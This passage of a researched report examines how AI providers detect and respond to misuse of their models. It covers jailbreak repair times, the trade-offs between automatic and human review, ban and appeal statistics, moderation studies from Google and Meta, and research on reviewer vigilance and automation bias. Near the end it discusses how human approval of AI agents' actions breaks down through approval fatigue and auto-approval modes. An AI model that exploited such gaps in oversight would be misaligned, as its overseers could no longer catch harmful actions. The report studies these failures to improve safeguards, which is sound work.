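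There is little later evidence on repair times. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi reviews Anthropic's August 2026 report at length but mentions no new figure. He notes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, seems to be much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The institute also developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Few attackers are that skilled, but those who are can probably find a vulnerability faster than a provider can fix it.

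The best-documented repair is that of Fable 5. The US government imposed export controls on 12 June, and the model returned 19 days later, on 1 July, with a retrained classifier. That period also included reviewing the evidence and negotiating with the government, so the technical work may have taken less time.

Anthropic had to suspend access for everyone because the order immediately barred foreign nationals and the company could not reliably check nationality in real time. It is far from clear that the jailbreak justified this. Willison (2026) quotes an Atlantic article in which Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had read the White House's report on the incident, described the behaviour as "the model working as intended" for defence. Moussouris said Anthropic was not paying her. CNAS said in late June that the jailbreak's severity was still disputed, and argued for a standing process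 to match the response to the risk.

Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that could help. It scores each jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which staff may raise but not lower. A jailbreak gets a 0 if other tools already offer everything it unlocks.

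Anthropic proposes to start deploying temporary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, without waiting for a full repair. It is also creating a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. OpenAI says it has a 24-hour rapid-response programme for new findings. These arrangements should speed up decisions, but neither company has published how long a typical repair takes.

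### Acting first and reviewing later

Fast automatic action can punish innocent people at scale. In the earlier example of 100 million exchanges, the monitor flagged 95 harmful exchanges and about 50,000 harmless ones. Suppose that wrongly stopping a reply causes an innocent user 1 unit of harm, and correctly stopping one prevents 1,000 units. Stopping every flagged reply would then prevent 95,000 units of harm and cause about 50,000.

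Suppose the provider instead suspends the account each time. A suspension might prevent twice as much harm, or 2,000 units, but cause 500 units of harm to an innocent user. In total, the provider would prevent 190,000 units of harm and cause 25 million. The same flags can therefore be reason enough to stop a reply but not to suspend an account.

More generally, if p is the probability that a flag is correct, C the cost to an innocent user and H the harm that the response would prevent, acting is worthwhile when

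p > C ÷ (C + H)

With these invented figures, p has to exceed about 0.1% to justify stopping a reply and 20% to justify suspending an account. Defenders of automatic action can reply that a provider should therefore start with steps that are easy to reverse, such as stopping a reply or pausing a task, and suspend the account only after it has more evidence. The suspected romance scammer from the earlier example, with a probability of 75%, is above the threshold for suspension. But one in four such suspensions would affect an honest user, which is a good reason to make them temporary until a person has reviewed the case.

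This is a strong reply, but some steps are harder to reverse than they look. Restarting an agent may not repair a half-finished change, and a user who does not know about a restriction cannot ask the provider to lift it. Starting with mild restrictions also gives a real attacker more time. If an intrusion takes three hours, suspending the account the next morning is too late. The provider may therefore have to suspend accounts automatically on weaker evidence than it would like, leaving wrongly suspended users to wait for a reviewer.

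## How many flags people can review and which ones they should see

How long those users wait depends on how many cases arrive and how quickly reviewers clear them. As a rough indication of scale, Anthropic reports that from January to June 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans.

### The work behind 11.4 million bans

Those six months had 181 days, so Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day. Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes to check a ban and spends six hours a day reviewing. Checking every ban would then take

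63,000 × 5 minutes ÷ 360 minutes per reviewer ≈ 875 reviewers

on duty every day, or about 1,225 employees if each works five days a week. The five minutes and the six hours are assumptions. At one minute per ban the answer would be 175 reviewers on duty, and at twenty minutes it would be 3,500.

Reviewing appeals is a much smaller job. About 2,200 arrive each day, which would take 31 reviewers at five minutes per appeal. An appeal probably takes longer because the reviewer has to weigh what the user adds, but even at twenty minutes per appeal, about 122 reviewers would be enough.

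Anthropic could afford 875 reviewers, but it does not say how many of its bans get human review before taking effect. Its February 2026 overview for the EU describes detection and enforcement systems that run on classifiers built from Claude, so many of the bans are probably automatic. Checking every flag would take more people than checking every ban, since some flags lead only to a warning or to no action.

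The total is also a poor measure of how much misuse there was. Anthropic bans accounts for breaking its usage rules, breaching its terms of service or connecting from a country it does not serve, and it does not break the total down by reason. Someone banned for their location may have made only harmless requests. A reviewer could confirm a location ban in seconds but might need days to investigate a suspected weapons project.

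Many banned accounts can belong to the same operator. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which concerns companies that train their own models on Claude's output, describes a reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned one of these accounts, a new one replaced it. Reviewing 20,000 accounts at five minutes each would take one reviewer 278 working days. An investigator who recognised the network could deal with them all in one decision, provided none belonged to innocent customers.

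The workload has also grown quickly. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts and received 52,000 appeals. Both numbers rose nearly eightfold in the following six months, so a team that could barely keep up with appeals in December would have fallen far behind by June.

### Why 10.6% is not the error rate

Anthropic overturned 42,000 of 398,000 appealed bans, or 10.6%. Users appealed only about 3.5% of its 11.4 million bans, and those who did are not a random sample. A spammer with thousands of accounts may not bother to appeal, while an innocent programmer who needs the tool for work has a strong reason to. Other innocent users may switch to a different chatbot instead. So 1.2 million, which is 10.6% of all bans, is not a reliable estimate of how many were wrong.

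If the staff who hear appeals always decide correctly, then

error rate of bans = (overturned bans ÷ all bans) ÷ share of wrongly banned users who appeal

The first part is 42,000 ÷ 11.4 million, or 0.37%. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the second part, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Share of wrongly banned users who appeal | Wrong bans | Error rate of bans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 42,000 | 0.37% |
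| 37% | 114,000 | 1% |
| 10% | 420,000 | 3.7% |
| 3.5% | 1.2 million | 10.6% |

So the error rate is 10.6% only if wrongly banned users appeal as rarely as other banned users. They probably appeal more often, which would make the true rate lower. But if reviewers reject some valid appeals, the true rate is higher than the formula gives.

The share of appeals that succeed has also jumped to 10.6%, from 2.9% in the first half of 2025 (about 1,000 of 35,000 appeals) and 3.3% in the second half. Anthropic gives no explanation. Its systems could have made more mistakes, perhaps because one faulty rule hit many honest users, but it is also possible that reviewers became more lenient or that different people appealed. Overturned bans rose about 25-fold while bans rose eightfold, which is at least a reason to check the bans.

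Procedure can also affect the share of decisions that go against a platform. TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* covers an independent body that hears users' disputes with social networks. More than three-quarters of its decisions went against the platforms, but in some of those cases the user won by default because the platform had never sent the disputed content.

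### Why waiting times grow so suddenly

A team that can clear slightly more cases than it receives may seem to have enough people. In practice its queue can be very long. For a single reviewer, a standard formula is

average time in the system = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of cases the reviewer can clear in an hour, λ is the number that arrive in an hour, and the time covers both the wait and the review. The formula assumes that cases arrive at random and that most are quick while a few take much longer.

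At five minutes per case, μ is 12.

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time per case | Average number of open cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 1 |
| 9 | 75% | 20 minutes | 3 |
| 11 | 92% | 1 hour | 11 |
| 11.9 | 99% | 10 hours | 119 |

Raising arrivals from 11 to 11.9 an hour, an increase of only 8%, makes cases take ten times as long. A provider could cause that increase by slightly lowering a classifier's threshold. The delay comes from random bursts. When several cases arrive together, the reviewer needs spare time to catch up, and at 11.9 arrivals an hour there is only enough for one extra case every ten hours. At 13 arrivals an hour the reviewer can't catch up, and the backlog grows by one case an hour.

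These are working hours, so a ten-hour delay can mean that a user waits until the next day or later.

A temporary surge can also create a backlog that lasts much longer than the surge. Suppose a new jailbreak spreads online and arrivals rise from 11 to 15 an hour for eight hours. The reviewer, who handles 12 cases an hour, falls 24 cases behind. Once arrivals return to 11, the reviewer can reduce the backlog by only one case an hour, so clearing it takes another 24 hours of work.

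Cases get through review much faster when reviewers share a queue, because whoever is free takes the next case. If ten reviewers each had a separate queue with 11.9 arrivals an hour, cases would take an average of ten hours to get through review. If they shared one queue, with 119 arrivals an hour and the capacity to clear 120, the average would fall to about an hour. But reviewers can share a queue only if they can all judge the same cases. If a provider has only one reviewer who reads Hindi, or only one who understands virology, that reviewer has to handle all of those cases alone.

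### Triage, sampling and first review by a model

Triage means taking cases in order of urgency instead of order of arrival. Severity alone is a poor guide, because a severe flag may be almost certainly false and may take an hour to check. A better measure is the harm a reviewer can expect to prevent for each minute of work:

priority = probability of misuse × harm per hour of delay ÷ minutes needed for review

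Suppose a suspected romance scam has a 75% chance of being real, would cause 100 units of harm an hour if real, and takes five minutes to check. Its priority is 0.75 × 100 ÷ 5 = 15. A suspected threat of violence has a 5% chance of being real, would cause 10,000 units of harm an hour if real, and takes twenty minutes to check. Its priority is 0.05 × 10,000 ÷ 20 = 25, so the reviewer should open it first.

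Triage speeds up urgent cases without adding capacity. If 2 of the 11.9 cases an hour are urgent, and the reviewer interrupts other work to handle them, the formula gives an average of 1 ÷ (12 − 2) hours, or six minutes, for the urgent ones. The other cases then take about twelve hours instead of ten. This is worthwhile if the monitor ranks cases correctly, but if it mistakes a real threat for a tasteless joke, the threat goes to the back of the slower queue. Raising a case's priority as it gets older limits the damage, since every case eventually reaches the front.

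The most serious categories can be small enough for people to handle. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation, or about 83 a day. Of these, 12,614 came from matching files with known illegal images, which leaves little for a person to judge. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new images, and 193 concerned matters such as grooming, trafficking or imminent risk to a child, which together make about twelve reports a day.

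Providers can also have a model review flags before people do, as Microsoft does by default on Azure. Some teams read only the few records that remain. Anthropic's researchers hand-check about 50 records a week from monitoring of the company's internal model use, according to a passage of its August 2026 risk report quoted by thezvi.

Reviewers can also check a random sample of bans to estimate how often the automatic decisions are wrong. If they checked 1,000 bans and found 50 mistakes, the estimated error rate would be 5%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. At five minutes each, this would take 83 hours, or nearly three weeks for one person. A sample of this size would work about as well for 11.4 million bans as for 1.45 million. Missed misuse is much harder to measure this way because it is so rare among unflagged exchanges that a sample would probably contain none.

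Reviewing a random sample of bans would settle the question that appeals leave open, and a company of Anthropic's size could easily afford it. It would not help wrongly banned users outside the sample unless the company used the results to find and reverse similar mistakes.

### When a person is worth waiting for

Software can act on a flag immediately, while a reviewer may need an hour or a day. Without review, the earlier rule for automatic action applies. If p is the probability that a flagged account is misusing the model, C_wrong the cost of acting against an innocent user and C_miss the cost of leaving real misuse alone, software should act when

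p > C_wrong ÷ (C_wrong + C_miss)

With the figures used earlier for a suspension, C_wrong is 500 and C_miss is 2,000, which puts the threshold at 20%.

Review adds a third choice. It costs R in staff time, and if the account really is misusing the model, it also allows harm D during the delay. With a reviewer who always decides correctly,

expected cost of waiting for review = R + p × D

Suppose R is 5 units and real misuse causes 100 units of harm an hour until the total reaches 2,000. The choices for the suspected romance scammer, whose probability of misuse is 75%, compare as follows.

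| Choice | Expected cost |
| --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0.75 × 2,000 = 1,500 |
| Suspend the account automatically | 0.25 × 500 = 125 |
| Wait one hour for a reviewer | 5 + 0.75 × 100 = 80 |
| Wait ten hours for a reviewer | 5 + 0.75 × 1,000 = 755 |

A reviewer is worth waiting for if the queue takes an hour, but not if it takes ten. More generally, waiting beats both automatic suspension and doing nothing when

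R ÷ (C_miss − D) < p < (C_wrong − R) ÷ (C_wrong + D)

With a one-hour delay, this range runs from 0.3% to 82.5%, which covers almost every doubtful case. With a ten-hour delay, it narrows to between 0.5% and 33%. An 8% increase in arrivals could therefore justify handing many decisions to software, even if the software had not improved.

The range is narrower for fast attacks. If an intrusion does all of its damage within three hours, a one-hour delay allows a third of that damage, and waiting makes sense only up to a probability of about 42%. A reviewer who arrives after ten hours cannot prevent any of the damage.

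Reviewers also make mistakes. If the reviewer in the one-hour example clears one in ten real scammers, each of them causes the remaining 1,900 units of harm. This adds 0.75 × 0.1 × 1,900 = 142.5 to the total for waiting, bringing it to 222.5. Automatic suspension, at 125, is then the better choice.

The provider can instead suspend the account first and have someone review the decision afterwards. If an innocent user loses 25 units for each hour of suspension, and the reviewer decides correctly, this costs 5 + 0.25 × 25 ≈ 11 with a one-hour queue and about 68 with a ten-hour queue. Both are lower than any cost in the table. For an account with only a 5% probability of being malicious, leaving it active during a one-hour wait costs 10, while suspending it first costs about 29. With these figures, the two options cost the same at a probability of 20%, which is also the threshold for automatic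 action. A provider can therefore use that threshold to decide whether to suspend an account during the wait, as long as the suspension is easy to reverse.

All of this requires p to be an accurate probability. The general models Hu tested were overconfident, so only half of the accounts that such a model scores at 75% might be guilty.

### Passing on the cases where people do better

One way to choose cases for reviewers is to send them the ones the classifier is least sure about. On Azure, for instance, Microsoft employees take over uncertain cases. But these cases may be just as hard for a person to judge.

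Suppose 200 flagged cases come in two kinds, and reviewers have time for 100 of them. The numbers are invented.

| Kind of case | Wrong if the machine decides | Wrong if a reviewer decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 cases with slang that the reviewers do not know | 30 | 40 |
| 100 cases of security work that the reviewers know well | 20 | 5 |

The machine makes more mistakes on the slang, so a system that passes uncertain cases to reviewers would probably send them those. The reviewers would then make 40 mistakes on the slang and the machine 20 on the security cases. That total of 60 is worse than the 50 the machine would make with no reviewers. If the reviewers got the security cases instead, they would make 5 mistakes and the machine would make 30 on the slang, for a total of 35.

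Researchers call the alternative learning to defer. The system learns to give a verdict and also to decide whether to keep the case or pass it on. If it keeps a case, training penalises it for its own mistakes. If it passes the case on, training penalises it for the reviewer's mistakes, plus a fixed charge for the reviewer's time. The system therefore learns to pass on a case when

expected cost of the machine's mistakes − expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes > charge for review

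The provider can raise the penalty for referring a case to human reviewers until the number of referred cases fits the staff it has. The classifier can also specialise in the cases it will decide itself, because improving its accuracy on cases that people will decide anyway brings little benefit.

The data is hard to get. The system needs examples of how reviewers decide many kinds of cases, including those that are easy for the classifier and would normally never reach them. It also needs the correct answers, which may not be available when even an investigation cannot establish whether a scientist's work was legitimate. The data can also go out of date as reviewers change. If the security specialist leaves, the system will keep sending security cases to someone who may be no better at them than the classifier. Reviewers who did well with ten cases a day may also do worse with seventy, partly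 because attention lapses during long stretches of similar work.

### Google's test of five ways to divide the work

In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2025) at Google tested five simpler ways to combine a language model with the people who judge online comments. They used 10,000 real English comments for each of four kinds of violation (hate speech, violent extremism, harassment and election misinformation) and 10,000 that broke no rules. Google's human raters had already judged all 50,000, and the researchers treated those verdicts as correct. They gave PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, the written policy and five similar comments with their verdicts.

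The researchers asked the model whether a comment broke the policy and used its probability of answering "yes" as a score. By moving the threshold, they could use the same instructions for different jobs. The ranges below run from the hardest of the four policies to the easiest.

| Arrangement | What the model does | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-filtering | Removes clearly harmless comments from the queue | Removed 54.5–98.2% of harmless comments while passing on 99% of violations |
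| Rapid escalation | Acts on clear violations without a person | Caught 48.8–99.7% of violations with 95% precision |
| Autonomous rating | Decides every case | Agreed with the human verdict 90.1–98.2% of the time |
| Checking people's verdicts | Judges the same comments and sends disagreements to more raters | Disagreed with 7.4% of 80,000 verdicts |
| Assisting people | Highlights the words that may break a rule | Tested only on a live queue |

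Election misinformation was by far the easiest policy. For hate speech and harassment, no threshold gave 99% precision, so a company that required that precision before acting automatically would have had to leave those cases to people.

The researchers examined 400 cases in which the model and the raters disagreed. On average across the four policies, they judged the human rater right 48% of the time and the model right 42% of the time, and in the rest they lacked the context to decide. These figures are rough because the researchers were not trained raters. Still, checking raters' decisions against a model's seems to be a way to uncover many human mistakes, even if the model is slightly less accurate overall.

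Thomas and colleagues then tested pre-filtering on a live queue of user reports, about 90% of which were mistaken. The model judged 2,700 items over 30 days without affecting any decisions. With a threshold that kept 95.1% of violations, it would have removed 41.5% of the queue.

That would greatly help an overloaded reviewer. If 11.9 cases an hour fell by 41.5%, to about 7, the average time would drop from ten hours to 12 minutes, according to the queue formula. If the remaining cases were harder and took seven minutes each instead of five, the average would be 37 minutes.

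But the filter only modestly increased the share of violations in the queue. Of every 1,000 reports, about 100 are violations. The model would send reviewers 585 reports, including 95 of the violations, so they would see about five harmless reports for each violation, compared with nine before. The model removed less than half of the harmless reports, whereas on the test comments it had removed at least 85% while catching a similar share of violations. One likely reason is that the live version had to cover more than 20 policies with a single set of simplified instructions, which the researchers had made broad to avoid missing violations.

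In a separate pilot, the model highlighted suspicious words for raters who had opted in. Their recall rose by 9 percentage points and their precision by 11 compared with their previous two weeks, and they took about as long per item. This is promising but fairly weak evidence, because each period covered only about 500 items and there was no comparison group, so practice or easier cases could explain the gains.

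Newer models would very probably do better than PaLM 2 on the same comments. It is less clear how well the results apply to misuse of language models. Half of the comments had eleven words or fewer, and accuracy was lower on longer ones, while a reviewer of misuse may have to read a conversation of many pages. The proportion of real violations is more comparable, at one in ten reports in Google's queue and about one in seven flags after two stages of screening in the earlier example.

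Models could also save reviewers a lot of reading. Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection* describes a survey by Google researchers of systems that summarise evidence and explain which policy applies. But the survey also cites research in which moderators were more likely to accept incorrect explanations when a model had written them fluently.

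### Meta's move from reviewers to models

Meta is going much further than Google's pilots. Its reviewers judge posts and advertisements instead of requests to a model, but they face the same shortage of time. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that models will take the lead in enforcement only where they consistently outperform the existing systems in all of Meta's tests. The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026) reports that the company will rely less on outside contractors as a result.

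In early results from Meta, one system found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta chose which results to publish, and they cover only a few policy areas, so they may not be typical.

By June, language models had taken over about half of the Meta review requests that would otherwise have gone to people, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) reports that Meta aims to exceed 90% by the end of the year, but only for specific formats.

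In November, employees described the results to the Guardian as "a mess". They said the models often miss nuance, especially outside English, and remove posts they should leave up, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Some of the remaining teams have two-thirds or half of their former staff, and users find it harder to get mistakes fixed. Meta rejected this description, saying that in its latest tests the models made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations.

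Both accounts could be true. Meta's figures are averages, and a model can do better than people overall while doing worse on difficult posts in less common languages. The improvement is also modest. If people wrongly removed 100 posts and caught 700 out of 1,000 violations, the models would wrongly remove 87 and catch 770. (Meta gives no such starting figures.)

Cheaper review also makes it easier to review more. If Meta used the models to make twice as many decisions, with 13% fewer mistakes per decision, total mistakes would rise by 74%. Some of the affected users would appeal, and Meta still has people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Automation could therefore increase the remaining staff's work.

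## Why reviewers miss rare cases and defer to the machine

Most of the waiting-time calculations assumed that reviewers always decide correctly. Real reviewers spend much of the day reading harmless conversations, often with a classifier's verdict on the screen. Psychologists have studied similar work since the 1940s, mostly in tasks modelled on watching radar, screening luggage and reading X-rays. They have found several ways accuracy suffers, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

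### Attention that fades on a long watch

During the Second World War, British aircrew who watched radar screens for German submarines missed more and more of them as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. Shalev describes the test Mackworth designed in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*. Participants watched a pointer move around a blank white face, one step per second. They had to report each time it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or in 1% of its movements.

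*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In later experiments, it was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

These figures probably don't transfer to people who review flags. A skip in Mackworth's test lasted only a moment, but a flagged conversation stays on the screen until the reviewer finishes with it. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals stay in view, according to Klein and Feltmate's *The vigilance decrement* (2025). *Vigilance and Target Detection* also describes complex tasks, with up to 36 sources to watch, in which people's performance declined little or not at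 all over several hours, although they missed signals throughout. Mackworth's result applies better to someone watching a live stream of alerts than to someone working through a queue at their own pace.

### Telling cases apart and deciding how much evidence is enough

Signal detection theory distinguishes two reasons a reviewer can miss a harmful case. The case may look just like a harmless one, or it may look somewhat suspicious but not suspicious enough to act on.

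Suppose each case gives the reviewer an impression of harmfulness, which we can write as a number. For harmless cases the numbers form a bell curve around 0, and for harmful cases they form a bell curve around d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), both with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer calls a case harmful if its number is above a threshold, k. Then

recall = Φ(d′ − k)

false positive rate = Φ(−k)

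where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The distance d′ is the reviewer's sensitivity, or ability to tell the two kinds of case apart. With d′ = 2 and k = 1, the reviewer catches 84% of harmful cases and wrongly condemns 16% of harmless ones.

If tiredness lowers d′ to 1 and the threshold stays the same, recall falls to 50% and the false positive rate remains 16%. If d′ stays at 2 but the threshold rises to 2, recall also falls to 50%, but the false positive rate drops to about 2%. A manager who counted only missed cases could not tell these two reviewers apart, although the first may need rest and the second different instructions.

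Psychologists have argued since the early 1960s about whether the vigilance decrement reflects lost sensitivity or a raised threshold for responding. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies found that sensitivity usually fell. Critics replied that people in these experiments make so few false alarms that the number can hardly fall further, so a raised threshold can look like lost sensitivity. Some recent analyses suggest a third explanation, that people stop paying attention altogether for short periods. Klein and Feltmate accept that some of the apparent losses in sensitivity are artefacts but think it would be wrong to dismiss them all.

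### How rarity raises the threshold

A high threshold can be a sensible response to rare cases. If a reviewer wants to make as few mistakes as possible, of either kind, the best threshold is

k = d′ ÷ 2 + ln((1 − p) ÷ p) ÷ d′

where p is the share of cases that are real misuse and ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies the formula to a reviewer whose d′ is always 2.

| Share of cases that are real misuse | Best threshold | Recall | False positive rate |
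| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |
| 15% | 1.87 | 55% | 3.1% |
| 1% | 3.30 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 0.2% | 4.11 | 1.8% | 0.002% |

In the earlier example of 100 million exchanges, 0.2% of flags were real misuse after one classifier and 15% after two. At 0.2%, a reviewer makes the fewest mistakes by dismissing almost every flag, including more than 98% of the real misuse. The second classifier therefore shortens the queue and also gives reviewers a reason to take each case seriously.

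The formula gives equal weight to a missed weapons project and a wrongly flagged student. If a miss is m times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold falls by ln(m) ÷ d′. When 1% of cases are real, a miss would have to count 99 times as much as a false alarm to bring the threshold back to 1. A company that rates its reviewers by the percentage of decisions they get right is in effect setting m to 1, which encourages them to dismiss real cases.

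People do not follow this formula exactly, but rarity affects them in the same direction. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search simulated luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when 50% of searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. One leading explanation is that when targets are rare, people give up searching sooner and demand more evidence before they call something a target.

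*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one rose by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Professionals shifted about as much as beginners. The direction of the effect is very consistent, but the 1.8 is probably too high, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts, and more than half of the results that qualified for the analysis lacked the necessary data.

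Most of these experiments took place in laboratories. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested the effect in a hospital for *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months, they slipped 50 X-rays with breast cancer and 50 without into the normal work of the hospital's screening service. Six radiologists later read the same 100 X-rays in a session where half showed cancer. The service had missed a much higher percentage of the cancers than these six did, so the difficulty of the images alone cannot explain its misses.

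The rarity of each type of target also matters. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by game players looking for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted items that appeared more than 1% of the time in 92% of cases, but those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time in only 27%. If misuse reviewers behave the same way, someone whose queue consists mostly of scams could overlook a request about nerve agents even when many of the flags are real.

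### Reasons to doubt that reviewers are like luggage screeners

Some misses are more like slips of the hand than errors of judgement. After hundreds of harmless images, people press "no" almost automatically. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that many misses disappeared when people could correct their last answer. A provider could easily let reviewers reopen the case they have just closed. Based on an experiment with 60 people, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributed misses to drifting attention instead.

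Rarity doesn't always lead to more misses. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes an experiment in which even beginners were no more likely to miss rare lesions than common ones, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

More importantly, reviewing a flag involves more classifying than searching, since the reviewer already has the text and must decide what it amounts to. In experiments where people sort items one at a time, rarity can push the threshold the other way. Caruso and colleagues explain that when a category becomes rarer and people get no feedback, they start to include milder examples in it. A reviewer who sees few real threats might begin to count angry jokes as threats. With feedback after every item, people instead become stricter about what they include.

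Misuse reviewers probably find out whether they were right in very few cases, since even an investigation may not settle what a user intended. Their thresholds could therefore drift either towards banning harmless users or towards dismissing real misuse. A provider would have to test its own staff to find out which.

### Accepting a verdict because the machine gave it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's verdict with too little checking. It can lead a reviewer to ban a user because the classifier was confident, or to overlook something in a conversation because the classifier did not flag it. Psychologists also use the word complacency for the habit of checking a usually reliable system too little. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete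 for a person's attention. A reviewer with a hundred cases waiting faces much the same competition for attention.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale of suspicion, each shown with a suggested rating supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

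| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Experience did help, which is a reason for providers to worry about staff turnover. However, the AI system was imaginary, so the experiment measured only how people respond to advice they believe comes from a machine. It also took place outside the clinic, so mistakes could not harm patients.

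People can also judge a case correctly and still follow wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors rated breast images and recommended what to do next. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong and the trainee's rating was right, the trainee still changed the recommendation to match the estimate 19.4% of the time. By analogy, a misuse reviewer might recognise a conversation as security research and suspend the account anyway, for fear of being the person who overruled the system before an attack.

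### When people and machines do worse together

People sometimes make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns of both this "algorithmic aversion" and automation bias.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the best evidence on the combined effect. It collected 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by about 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by about 0.23.

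The outcome depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI alone. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
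| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In the hotel task, the result fell below 73%, so people must have wrongly overruled the AI more often than they corrected it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. That would explain why the bird-watchers gained so much, though it is only a hypothesis.

Adding a reviewer can therefore make some of a provider's decisions worse, which supports the earlier case for learning to defer. But only three of the experiments divided the work in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance.

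The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so they are weak evidence about today's models. With better AI, adding a person would presumably lower accuracy on more tasks. The results also cover only measured performance, and a company may want a person to make a decision for other reasons, such as having someone accountable for it.

### Learning to ignore alerts

A reviewer who accepts too many of the machine's verdicts trusts it too much. Alert fatigue is almost the opposite problem, in which people stop taking alerts seriously after many false alarms and dismiss them with little or no checking. The same reviewer could do both, dismissing flags in a category that produces many false alarms while accepting any verdict the classifier gives with 99% confidence.

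Network security analysts perhaps have the job most similar to that of misuse reviewers. Software flags possible attacks, and the analysts investigate the alerts one by one. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes the work as monotonous and most of the alerts as false. It is hard to know how many real attacks analysts dismiss, because a dismissed attack may never be discovered.

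More recent evidence concerns people who use AI agents, many of which ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how users who must approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention, which researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic and Perplexity, which both make agents, have described this fatigue as a core weakness of approval prompts, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

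*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about AI agents and finds that users' review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users had turned on a "YOLO mode" that allows everything, to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 of the 105, the prompt did not give the user enough information. For example, it might show a short command that runs a script, but not what the script would do. The reports are not a random sample of agent use, so they cannot show how often approval fails.

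Sending reviewers more cases can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each case and finds that the safest policy sends fewer cases than the maximum. As an invented example, suppose a monitor sends a reviewer its 50 most suspicious cases each day. Ten are real, and the reviewer catches 90% of them, or nine. If the provider lowers the threshold and sends 500 cases, of which 15 are real, the hurried reviewer might catch only half, or 7.5 on average.

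That result depends on how fast people tire, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* did not measure this in real reviewers.

### How close the research comes to misuse reviewers

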